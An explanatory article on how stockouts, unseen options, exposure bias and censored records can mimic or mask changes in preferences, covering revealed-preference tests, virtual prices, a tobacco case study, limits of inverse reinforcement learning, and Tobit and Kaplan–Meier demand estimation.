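# Telling changes in preference from failures of observation in models of human demand

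## Why a change in choices need not mean a change in preferences

Economists, shopkeepers and designers of recommender systems (software that picks which songs, films or products to show a person) learn what people want mainly by watching what they do. A shop counts the loaves it sells, and a music service logs the tracks its users play. Engineers who work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) record how a person carries out a task and infer the reward that person is pursuing. All of them rely on revealed preference, the principle that someone who takes tea when coffee was also on offer prefers tea to coffee. This inference holds only if the coffee was on offer and the person knew about it, a condition that is easy to forget when working with recorded data.

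A preference is the way a person ranks options, whether or not those options are available. A customer who prefers rye bread to white still prefers it when the baker has no rye. Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option, and machine-learning researchers usually call it reward. Logs record behaviour, not preferences or utility, and behaviour also depends on what was in stock or in view. An observation failure is a record that misstates what people want because an option was missing, went unnoticed, never appeared on a screen or was never logged. Such a failure can make steady preferences appear to change, or hide a real change.

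### A shop that sells out

Suppose that customers want 12 loaves a day and the baker brings 10. The shop sells 10, and two people go home without bread. The figure of 12 is the latent demand, meaning what people would have taken had supply not limited them. The sales book holds something else:

sales = min(demand, stock)

One week the baker brings only 8 loaves. Demand is still 12, but sales drop by a fifth, from 10 to 8. Anyone who reads only the sales column will wrongly conclude that people want less bread (a false change).

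If the baker goes back to 10 loaves while demand rises to 15, sales are min(15, 10), which is 10, just as before. Five people a day now leave with nothing, up from two. This is a missed change, and no analysis of the sales column alone can detect it, because a run of sold-out days at constant stock looks the same whether demand is 11 or 1,100. *Learning When to Restart* (2025), which concerns sellers who must notice that demand has shifted and begin their estimates afresh, identifies the same problem, that sales carry no information about demand above the quantity ordered.

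A shop that sells out and then forecasts demand from its sales orders too little, sells out again and records another low number. In *FreshRetailNet-50K*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning and records 100 sales when customers wanted 200. They published hourly sales from 898 grocery stores in 18 Chinese cities, marking every hour in which a product was out of stock. In their forecasting experiments, models that ignored these marks underestimated demand by 7.37% on average. The error was much smaller than in the strawberry example, but it was always an underestimate. Most public sales data lack such marks, and the standard datasets for training forecasting models record the same zero whether nobody wanted a product or nobody could buy it.

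### From preference to record

Stock is only one of the things besides preference that affect sales. A person's choice set is the set of options they could actually have chosen at that moment, and researchers often have to guess what was in it. A study of where students enrol may lack the list of colleges that admitted each student, and a study of commuting may not show which trains were out of service that day. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) gives both examples.

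The consideration set is the part of the choice set that the person noticed and weighed. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) gives the example of a traveller who filters five hundred hotels by rating, price and stars until three remain. Such filters reflect something the traveller cares about, whereas simply overlooking an option does not reflect a preference. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. A robot that watches the purchase and assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that this person likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

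Usage of "choice set" varies. Barseghyan and colleagues call everything on the market the feasible set, and use "choice set" for the options a person actually chose from, whether supply or attention limited them. Distinguishing the two causes is still useful because they need different remedies. A shop can fix an empty shelf by baking more and an overlooked shelf by moving it.

Exposure is whether a system showed an option to a user. *Cross Pairwise Ranking for Unbiased Item Recommendation* (2022) puts the matter in one line: an interaction happens when the user likes the item and observes it, so that

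interaction = liking × observation

with each term either 0 or 1. For zeros and ones a product is the same thing as a minimum, so this is the baker's formula again, with liking in the place of demand and observation in the place of stock. A zero in the log fits an item the user dislikes, and equally one the user never saw. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) applies the point to library ebooks that nobody has opened, where a librarian might be tempted to read lack of use as lack of demand.

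Recommender researchers often treat "shown" and "observed" as the same event, as *Unbiased Collaborative Filtering with Fair Sampling* (2025) does in its definitions. But a user can scroll past an item without taking it in, so a log of what appeared on the screen does not establish what the user considered. Propensity is the probability that the system showed an option, or that an outcome was recorded. Propensities are rarely equal, because popular items tend to be shown more than obscure ones.

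Finally, the record itself may be incomplete. *Distorted correlations among censored data* (Barchard and Russell, 2023) describes an observer who notes that a child smiled twice in five minutes. The child may have smiled more often, but too briefly for the observer to notice or with its face turned away.

Each of these stages can produce the same fall in the same column. On the baker's ordinary day ten loaves arrive, ten sell and none remain. Here are five ways for recorded sales to drop to eight:

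| What changed | What happened in the shop | Recorded sales | Loaves left at closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Four of the twelve would-be buyers now like rolls better | 8 | 2 |
| Choice set | The baker brings 8 loaves | 8 | 0 |
| Consideration set | The loaves move to a low shelf and four buyers overlook them | 8 | 2 |
| Exposure | Customers order by app, and the app stops showing the loaf to four of them | 8 | 2 |
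| Record | Ten people buy, but the assistant rings up two loaves as sundries | 8 | 0 |

Suppose a bakery's recorded sales of bread fall from ten loaves to eight. Checking the shelf and the delivery note can help narrow down the cause. If the shelf is empty and only eight loaves were delivered, the cause is probably supply. If the shelf is empty but ten were delivered, the till record is probably wrong. If ten were delivered and two are left, customers may want the bread less, notice it less or come across it less often, and counting loaves for another year will not show which.

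The categories can also overlap. If the app had promoted rolls for months and its users had come to like rolls better as a result, their preferences would really have changed, and the system measuring the change would have caused it. This is called induced preference change.

### Censored, truncated and missing data

Statisticians have names for the different ways a record can be incomplete, each of which needs a different remedy. Censoring means recording only that a quantity reached a limit. If a shop sells four units and has some left, demand was four, but if it sells four and the shelf is empty, demand was at least four (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026, *The Data Debt of Stockouts*). A useful record gives the smaller of demand and stock, and a flag for which of the two it is. A sales book with no stock column lacks this flag, so an entry of 10 could mean that demand was exactly 10 or at least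 10.

With truncation, the case is missing from the data altogether. Barchard and Russell find both censoring and truncation in the grades of graduate students. Most students get an A, which hides the differences among the strong ones (censoring), and applicants whom the university turned away have no graduate grades at all (truncation). *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* describes a fleet of power transformers monitored from 1980 onward. The records include no transformer that failed before 1980, so old equipment looks sturdier than it was. In the bakery, truncation would mean that the shopkeeper keeps no page for the days when the oven broke down. Truncation is the worse fault, because a censored entry at least shows that something lies beyond the recorded value.

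A third vocabulary, which the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976, sorts missing values by why they are missing. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates it with a school survey of age, gender and obesity in which some pupils leave out their weight. If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the weights are missing completely at random, and the remaining forms are a fair sample. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to answer out of rebelliousness, the weights are missing at random. This name misleads many readers, because the refusals do follow a pattern. But the pattern depends on age, which the school has on file, so the missing weights can be estimated from pupils of the same age who answered. If obese pupils hide their weight out of embarrassment, the weights are missing not at random, because whether a weight is missing depends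 on the weight itself. The pupils who answered are then lighter on average than all pupils of their age.

Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, state the exact condition for data to be missing at random. For every pattern of missing values, the probability of that pattern, given the observed values, must not depend on the missing ones.

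Records of what people want tend to fail this test. *PUID* (2026), a study of recommender systems, notes that whether users rate an item often depends on how much they like it. Sales records from stores that sell out fail it too. In the Chinese grocery data, stockout rates fall below 2% after the 6 a.m. restocking and reach 26% by 8 p.m. Although the data include the hour, comparing stores at the same hour may not solve the problem, because those that still have strawberries at 8 p.m. will tend to be the ones where fewer people wanted them.

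Treating a sold-out day as missing data also discards the fact that demand was at least ten. An analyst who keeps that minimum can often do better, by using high-stock days to estimate the demand hidden on low-stock days. This works if the baker's stock decisions were unrelated to the coming demand. Chen and colleagues study a case where they are related, because the manager stocks more when an unrecorded forecast predicts a busy day. The high-stock days are then the busy ones, so they are a poor guide to demand on other days. This is informative censoring, which means that whether a quantity is censored is related to its hidden value, even after accounting for everything on record.

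### The logit choice rule

To get from choices back to utilities, an analyst needs a rule that connects them. The usual one allows for some randomness, because people are inconsistent and because an observer never sees everything that bears on a choice. For an option i in a choice set C, with utilities u,

P(i | C) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ), summing over every option j in C.

Economists call this the logit rule. McFadden's survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) traces it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities. Machine-learning researchers call it the Boltzmann or softmax rule and usually multiply each utility by a number β. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they almost always take the best option. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026), the rule is the default model of random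 choice in reinforcement learning and underlies both a leading form of IRL and the standard way of learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs.

In a logit model, the probability of choosing an option is its exp(utility) divided by the sum of exp(utility) over every option available, so a new option lowers the probability of the others even if their utilities stay the same. Suppose exp(utility) is 3 for a loaf, 1 for a roll and 1 for buying nothing. The loaf's probability is 3/5, or 60%. If a stall next door starts selling bagels, also with a value of 1, the loaf's probability falls to 3/6, or 50%. Now suppose the shop counts the people who come down the street but not the bagels they buy. Bagel buyers are then recorded as buying nothing, which raises that group to a third of the total. An analyst who still assumes the original three options will divide one half by one third and estimate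 the loaf's exp(utility) at 1.5 instead of 3. The loaf's estimated utility has fallen by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) because the analyst left bagels out of the choice set.

The opposite error also occurs. When the rolls sell out, the probability of choosing the loaf rises to 3/4, and customers appear to like it more than before. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, point out that a retailer who counts inventory only when restocking does not know when each product ran out, and so does not know which denominator applied to which customer. If a person noticed only one option, as the peanut buyer did, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the probability is 1 whatever the utility and the purchase carries no information about preference.

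The logit rule assumes what Luce called independence from irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. McFadden's survey gives an example where this assumption fails. People who are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle are also offered a second bicycle in another colour. We would expect half of them still to take the pony, but the rule predicts that a third will choose each option. People also depart from their own best choice in systematic ways that random noise does not describe, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues. These faults affect any utility estimated with the rule, even when the choice set is right.

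### The order of questions

An analyst who first tries to explain a change in choices by preferences will nearly always find a preference that fits. It is safer to consider preferences only after working through five questions in order.

1. What could people choose? Delivery notes, hourly stock counts and timetables bear on this, and so does the stall next door.

2. What did they notice? Shelf positions, search filters and logs of what appeared on each screen help, though they show only what a person had the opportunity to see.

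3. What got into the record? The analyst needs to know whether a zero can mean "sold out", whether a figure is exact or a floor, and whether whole days or customers are absent.

4. What remains for preference to explain? The remainder is usually smaller than the raw change, and some of it belongs to other causes. Demand can rise from 12 to 15 because three people moved into the street. In the grocery records of Wang and colleagues, a promotion typically multiplied sales by 1.43, and rain went with an 11% rise in demand for vegetables, probably because shoppers were avoiding outdoor markets. Nobody's taste in vegetables need have changed.

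5. What new observation would decide it? This is a question about identification: whether unlimited data of a given kind, with stated assumptions, would determine the answer. Sometimes such data only narrow the answer to a set of possibilities, which is partial identification. Records of choices by themselves often cannot settle whether preferences moved, and where that is so, more of the same records will not help.

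The baker's case is one of the easier ones. He can bring 20 loaves a day for a fortnight and count how many sell. If 15 sell each day, he knows that present demand is 15 loaves a day. He still does not know whether demand has risen, because his old records show only that it was at least ten. To find out, he would have needed to stock more than he could sell for a fortnight the year before.

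## What choice data alone cannot settle

In the bakery, prices stayed the same and only sales changed. Economists who study household budgets usually have more information, because they know the price of each good and how much of it a person bought over many periods. When prices change, a person can afford different combinations of goods, and their choice from one set may contradict their choice from another. Such a contradiction does not by itself prove that their preferences changed.

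A customer has £5 a week to spend on rye and white loaves. The numbers come from an example in Varian (1988), *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*.

| | Price of rye | Price of white | Her basket | Cost of her basket | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 rye, 2 white | £5 | £4 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 2 rye, 1 white | £5 | £4 |

In each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had a pound left over, so by revealed preference she preferred the basket she chose. Nobody with one fixed ranking who always prefers more bread to less could have made both choices.

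The economist Sydney Afriat found the general form of this test in 1967, and Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, give a compact statement of it. Write pₜ for the prices in period t, qₜ for the quantities in the basket, and p·q for what a basket costs. A single utility function can account for all the choices exactly when there are numbers vₜ and λₜ for each period, with every λₜ above zero, such that

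vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) for every pair of periods s and t.

Here vₜ is the utility of the basket, and λₜ is the marginal utility of money, or the extra utility one more pound would have brought. Under the inequality, another basket can be better than the chosen one only by as much as its extra cost would justify. The customer fails the test because week 1 prices require v₂ ≤ v₁ − λ₁ and week 2 prices require v₁ ≤ v₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive.

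### Virtual prices

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, let tastes move by adding a term to the utility function:

uₜ(q) = v(q) + αₜ·q

The base utility v never changes. The list αₜ has one number per good, which raises or lowers the value of each extra unit of that good in period t. A person who maximises this utility within a budget will buy each good up to the point where the last unit brings as much utility as the money it costs:

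∂v/∂qᵢ + αᵢ = λpᵢ

Moving the taste term to the other side gives

∂v/∂qᵢ = λ(pᵢ − αᵢ/λ)

This is the condition for a person whose tastes never changed and who faces a price of pᵢ − αᵢ/λ, which economists call the virtual price. The taste wedge, αᵢ/λ, is the change in what a person whose tastes did change would pay for one more unit. If the person with stable tastes also has a virtual budget, just large enough to buy the observed basket at virtual prices, the two people buy exactly the same things.

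Suppose the customer went off white bread in week 2, so that each white loaf was worth £1.50 less to her. The virtual price of a white loaf is then £1 + £1.50, or £2.50. At that price her week 2 basket costs £6.50 and the week 1 basket costs £7, so the week 1 basket was unaffordable and there is no contradiction. Any virtual price above £2 would also remove the contradiction.

Economists first developed virtual budgets to study rationing. Adams and colleagues trace the idea to Rothbarth (1941), *The Measurement of Changes in Real Income under Conditions of Rationing*, and Neary and Roberts (1980), *The theory of household behaviour under rationing*. Barten and Bettendorf (1995), in *Rationnement dans les systèmes de demande*, describe virtual prices under rationing as those at which a consumer free to buy any amount would choose the ration.

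So let the customer's tastes stay as they were, and let the shop have one white loaf left when she arrives in week 2. She buys it for £1 and spends the other £4 on two rye loaves, which is the same basket as before. In the algebra, a limit on white loaves adds a penalty μ, zero or more, that measures how much she would gain from a slightly looser limit:

∂v/∂q = λ(p + μ/λ)

Here μ takes the place of −α in the taste equation. Her till receipt is the same whether she values white bread £1.50 a loaf less or the shelf was empty and she would have paid £1.50 above the ticket price for another loaf, so a virtual price of £2.50 may mean either.

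A shortage can only push the virtual price above the ticket price, so its start looks like a weaker preference for the good, and its end can look like a stronger one. The derivation assumes that extra units bring diminishing returns and that the consumer buys some of each good. Podkaminer (1984), in *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing*, argued that Neary and Roberts's results linking rationed to unrationed demand hold only in restricted circumstances.

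### One good is enough

Adams and colleagues proved that changes in taste for just one good can account for any finite set of prices and quantities, as long as the person never buys the same quantity of that good twice. This is stronger than the unsurprising result that taste changes can explain any data if tastes for every good can shift in every period.

The proof works by making the good's virtual price very high. Suppose the virtual price of white bread is high enough in both weeks to outweigh the cost of everything else. A basket with more white loaves then always costs more, so the customer never turns down an affordable basket with more white bread than the one she chose. Her choices are therefore consistent, because they amount to ranking baskets by their number of white loaves.

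The two baskets are also consistent if each rye loaf became worth over £1 more to the customer in week 2. So the data do not show whether tastes changed or, if they did, for which good.

The theorem requires the quantity to vary. If a household buys no tobacco in 1990 and none in 1992, the virtual price of tobacco drops out of any comparison between those two years, and the household's other purchases must be consistent on their own. The data can therefore still refute the model, but only within groups of periods that have the same quantity.

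The result is close to one that Varian proved in 1988. He showed that if an economist sees how much of a good a person buys but never its price, and the quantity always varies, then the theory of utility maximisation places no restriction on the remaining data. An unknown taste wedge has the same effect as an unknown price, because the virtual price is the known price minus an unknown number. Varian also showed that nothing can be tested in the reverse case, where the price is known but the quantity is not. Van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, found a counterexample to the printed proof of this second theorem and supplied a new proof. Varian concluded more generally that the theory's restrictions "only apply when we have observed the entire choice set". Hardly any real data set meets this condition, because the choice also includes savings and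 plans for future spending.

### Tobacco in the United Kingdom, 1980–2000

Adams and colleagues responded by looking for the smallest taste change that would make the data consistent. Their procedure picks the values of v, λ and α that minimise the sum of squared α while satisfying Afriat's inequalities at virtual prices. It fixes α at zero in a base period. It also sets an arbitrary scale for utility, because doubling every utility number would double every α without changing behaviour.

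They applied it to tobacco, which became more expensive relative to other everyday goods between 1980 and 2000 while the public learned more about its dangers. The Family Expenditure Survey interviewed about 7,000 different households each year, so they could not follow individuals and instead followed a birth cohort, people aged 25 to 35 in 1980. They used every second year of data to weaken the effect of habit. They split the cohort into people who had left school at the legal minimum age and people who had stayed on. Within each group they looked at three points in the distribution of tobacco's share of spending: the 55th percentile (light smokers), the 65th (moderate) and the 75th (heavy).

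Treating a percentile as one person over twenty years assumes that changes in taste or price never reorder the smokers within an education group. The data were also censored, because many households buy no tobacco, and a zero could come from someone who is nearly tempted or from someone who would not smoke even if cigarettes were free. The study therefore used censored quantile regression, which estimates percentiles of an underlying demand that the survey records only when it is above zero. Percentiles work better here than averages because a percentile above zero stays the same however far below zero the hidden values lie.

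Rising incomes caused another difficulty. If people can afford more of everything each year, their later choices hardly ever contradict their earlier ones, and the test has little power. The study therefore estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money to afford its previous basket at the new prices. These are the estimated shares of spending on tobacco at those budgets:

| Smokers | Left school early, 1980 | Left school early, 2000 | Stayed on, 1980 | Stayed on, 2000 |
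|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

In all six groups, explaining the fall in smoking required some loss of taste for tobacco as well as the rise in price. Among light and moderate smokers, this loss was larger for people with more schooling, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two education groups did not overlap.

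Among heavy smokers the intervals overlapped, and the taste wedge for those who had left school early was indistinguishable from zero in several years. Adams and colleagues conclude that education is largely irrelevant to how heavy smokers' tastes developed, and suggest that addiction may be why. That conclusion is too strong, because intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, and in the bottom row of the table the two groups hardly seem to behave alike. When Adams and colleagues separated light from heavy drinkers, the gap between education groups remained statistically significant only for moderate smokers who drank little.

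Surveys of health beliefs partly fit the explanation. Between 1984 and 1996, the proportion who thought that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45.2% to 83.3% among the better educated and from 39.8% to 72.4% among the rest. The paper also gives 25.8% for the whole 1984 sample, which is hard to reconcile with the 1984 figure for either group. Adams and colleagues left a formal test of the link to later work.

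The procedure finds the smallest taste change that fits the data. It does not estimate the change that occurred, which could be far larger. For the bread customer, a loss of taste just over £1 a loaf is enough, but a loss of £5 or £50 fits equally well. Adams and colleagues show that the data put no limit on how far willingness to pay could have fallen. The procedure minimises the total change over all years, so its figure for a single year is not necessarily the smallest possible for that year. Another solution might have a smaller change in 1990 and a larger one in 1992.

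A minimal change of zero would not show that tastes stayed the same either. If cigarettes become more expensive while people are losing their taste for them, the price rise may be enough to explain the whole fall in smoking, and the minimal change will then be zero. α also includes the effects of anything else that influences smoking but is missing from the model. For example, the cohort aged twenty years during the study, and some members presumably quit when they had children. The result does show that, under the study's assumptions, rising prices with stable tastes cannot explain the fall in smoking, but it does not show how much of the fall came from prices and how much from changing tastes.

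### When the way of choosing is also unknown

Adams and colleagues assume that people choose what is best for them by their own judgement. Under this assumption, a smoker who has wanted to stop for ten years but still buys twenty cigarettes a day counts as having a steady taste for tobacco. To describe that smoker differently, the analyst needs a theory of how people fail to get what they want. IRL researchers call such a theory a behavioural model. It is a rule, such as the logit rule, that links a person's reward to their actions.

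Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be learned when the behavioural model is unknown too. They give the observer every advantage, including perfect knowledge of the person's policy, which is a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. A planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and all of a person's rationality and biases belong to the planner. The observer has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward R such that

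p(R) = π

Any reward R can fit the behaviour perfectly, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always returns the policy π. So the bread customer may value bread, or she may value nothing and buy bread by a fixed routine, or she may hate bread and be so bad at getting her way that she always does the opposite of what she wants. More generally, if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward −R, because the two reversals cancel.

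This ambiguity is worse than the ones IRL researchers already knew about. Doubling a reward changes no choice and does no harm. Other ambiguities shrink when the observer sees the person act in more environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof of this for one standard behavioural model. But more environments do not help when the behavioural model is unknown, because the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already covers every situation the person could meet. A machine that acted on the wrong split could do great harm. Whatever it does, its actions fall short of the best possible, under some reward consistent with all its observations, by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

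Occam's razor does not identify the right way to split a person's policy into a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any split that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so no split can be much simpler than the policy itself. Pairing an empty reward with a planner that returns one fixed policy whatever the reward adds only a line or two to the policy, so this split is among the simplest. Reversing a sensible split takes only two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's reward from its exact opposite. Both results hold for any programming language in which operations like these are short.

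The argument also depends on the sensible split being more complicated than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They support the conjecture by pointing out that a sensible split has to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and shifted more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include the size of each shift. They add that people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and that even one person's view can change from one occasion to another.

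This part of the argument is open to a serious objection. The sensible split is complicated, but that does not show that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. Human behaviour is also complicated, and if people do act by pursuing goals with limited skill, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those goals and limits. The degenerate splits would then be slightly longer, because they must include that program and add to it. The argument also seems to prove too much. A law of nature that lists every event could "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists have still found better laws by looking for simple ones.

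The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Simplicity may well be enough to predict what a person will do, however the program divides into parts. But to help the person, a machine has to know which part is the goal and which is the mistake, and a short program need not label them. There was no evolutionary pressure to store human goals separately. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later restatement, therefore rests on the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. This leaves open how much more, and a small addition could still be simple.

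These replies work less well against the reversed reward than against the fixed routine. A strict enough simplicity rule would reject any split with two unnecessary minus signs. But a planner that minimises costs is as natural as one that maximises rewards, so which version has the extra signs depends on how someone wrote the program. A decision between helping a person and thwarting them should not depend on that. Penalising slow programs does not help much either, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that the fixed routine with an empty reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

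People nonetheless routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore still work under their result, provided that somebody states and defends these assumptions.

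### Assumptions and data that can break the tie

One way to make the model testable is to limit how often tastes may change. Aprem and Krishnamurthy use the same taste term as Adams and colleagues but allow it to switch on only once, at an unknown date, and stay the same afterwards. Many data sets cannot satisfy this restriction, so the model can be rejected. When it fits, it also gives a date for the change. However, the restriction rules out gradual drifts in taste and fashions that come and go.

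Varian limits how much a person can have spent on unseen goods. Suppose the bread customer also buys butter at an unknown price, one pack in week 1 and two in week 2. Butter can reconcile her choices only if she spent at least £1 on it in week 1. If we know from her purse that she spent 50p, butter is not the explanation. Varian also notes that the theory can be tested again if the unseen goods do not affect how a person ranks the visible ones. In *Revealed Price Preference*, Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) instead assume that people weigh what they buy against the displeasure of spending. This gives a test that works when only some goods are on record.

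Assumptions about how people resemble each other can stand in for missing observations of one person. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests whether people have the same preferences in a couple as they do when single, without observing anyone marry or divorce. The test assumes, among other things, that people choose partners for their characteristics and not for their individual identity. Hubner rejects stable preferences in Dutch, Russian and Spanish household data. As with any such test, the data reject the combination of stable preferences and the other assumptions, so a reader who doubts the assumption about partners can attribute the rejection to it.

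Stock records can show whether an empty shelf could explain an apparent change in preference. If white bread sold out at ten in the morning, the lack of stock is enough to explain a high virtual price at eleven, without any change in taste. Without such records, an analyst has to infer both what was available and what people wanted, or deliberately vary the stock or the price.

When it is unclear how people choose, the analyst has to assume a behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that what remains ambiguous about the reward depends on that model. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but hyperbolic discounting, in which the pull of a reward grows sharply as it comes near, seems to fit people better. A smoker who resolves every night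 to quit and lights up every morning appears inconsistent under the first model, but may have wanted the same things all along under the second. Skalse and Abate note that researchers have tried to learn the behavioural model from data as a separate step, but ran into considerable practical difficulties.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table, holding a full house that only four tens can beat. Her opponent Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his manner suggests that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, one could check whether her code uses the odds or Bob's manner, as long as the names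 in the code mean what they appear to mean. With a human Alice, one could wait for a hand in which she knows that Bob has the better cards. If she calls then, most people would say that she wants him to win, but this assumes that she understands the rules of poker.

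## Recovering demand hidden by stockouts

Stock records make the bakery's problem much easier, at least for a single product. Suppose the baker also makes a walnut loaf that only a few people want, and records each morning how many he puts out. He puts out two on 40 days and four on 60 days.

| Loaves put out | Days | Sold 0 | Sold 1 | Sold 2 | Sold 3 | Sold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 (sold out) | | |
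| 4 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 9 (sold out) |

He sold 152 loaves in 100 days, an average of 1.52 a day. This probably underestimates demand, because the shelf emptied on 29 of those days. Excluding those 29 days makes the estimate worse, lowering it to 1.07 a day (76 loaves over 71 days). Busy days are the most likely to sell out, so excluding sellouts removes many of the busiest days from the sample.

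It is better to keep all 100 days and treat the sales on a sold-out day as a minimum.

### A likelihood for sold-out days

One way to do this is to assume a shape for demand, such as a bell curve, and find the version of that shape that makes the whole record most probable. An ordinary day contributes the density f at the exact quantity sold, y (for whole loaves, simply the probability of selling y). A sold-out day contributes a tail probability, the chance that demand D was at or above the stock c:

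L = ∏ f(yₜ) over ordinary days × ∏ P(D ≥ cₜ) over sold-out days

When the assumed distribution is normal, economists call this a Tobit model, after James Tobin. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tail probability is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

A bell curve suits a product that sells by the hundred better than it suits a walnut loaf. So suppose instead that, however many people have already wanted a loaf that day, there is the same chance p that nobody else will (a geometric distribution). A day on which three loaves sold and one was left has probability (1 − p)³p. A day that sold out at four has probability (1 − p)⁴, without the final p, because nobody knows whether demand stopped there. For all 100 days the likelihood is

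p⁷¹(1 − p)¹⁵²

which is largest when p = 71/223. Mean demand is then 152/71, or 2.14 loaves a day. The plain average divides the same 152 loaves by 100 days, while this estimate divides them by the 71 days on which the baker saw demand run out.

The estimate of mean demand depends on the assumed distribution. A Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent customers, gives a mean of 1.71. The geometric and Poisson distributions give nearly the same mean demand for the first four loaves of the day, 1.68 and 1.67. The difference between their overall estimates comes from customers who would have come after the fourth loaf was sold, and the baker has no data on them. Neither distribution fits well even where he does have data. The geometric predicts 32 days with no demand and the Poisson predicts 18, but he had 25.

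Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, combine the Tobit model with exponential smoothing, a forecasting method that adjusts a running estimate as each new figure arrives. Their method allows the stock level to change every day, provided the analyst knows it. In one test, they simulated hourly demand in a shop that restocks once a day. Their forecasts were very close to those of a model given the true demand, even when they lowered the daily stock from 140 units to 80. The test favoured their method because they drew the simulated demand from the same family of models that they fitted.

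In a simulated year of ordering, the Tobit forecasts were equally accurate at every target service level from 80% to 99%. Ordinary smoothing of the sales figures became less accurate as the target fell, because the shop sold out on more days, and its forecasts could then spiral downwards.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published an estimator that does not assume the shape of the distribution. Medical researchers use it for survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Sold-out days are similar, because demand was at least as high as sales but nobody observed the total.

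The method works up through demand levels one loaf at a time. At each level, it uses only the days when demand reached that level and the baker had enough stock to see whether demand went higher.

| Level of demand | Days that reached it with stock to spare | Days on which demand stopped there | Share stopping | Chance of demand above this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
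| 1 | 75 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

At level 2 the count falls from 75 to 30, of which 25 are days when demand stopped at one loaf and 20 are days when the baker put out two loaves and sold both. Those 20 days count in full at levels 0 and 1, and then drop out. The last column multiplies together the shares that did not stop, which is why statisticians also call this the product-limit estimator:

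P(D > d) = (1 − n₀/r₀) × (1 − n₁/r₁) × … × (1 − n_d/r_d)

Here r is the number of days in the table's second column and n is the number in its third. So the chances of demand for at least one, two, three and four loaves are 0.75, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, respectively. These are also the chances that there is a buyer for the first, second, third and fourth loaf of the day, so their sum, 1.70, is the mean of demand capped at four.

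The estimator in effect divides the 20 sold-out days in the proportions seen on days with more stock. It counts eight of them as days when exactly two people wanted a loaf, six as days when three did, and six as days when four or more did.

Suppose the baker had put out four loaves every day and then cut back to two. His mean daily sales would drop by about a quarter, from 1.70 loaves to 1.25, even though demand had not changed. Leaving out sold-out days would make this false drop larger, from 1.29 to 0.50. The Kaplan–Meier estimates for the first two loaves are 0.75 and 0.50 both before and after the cut, so they correctly show no change.

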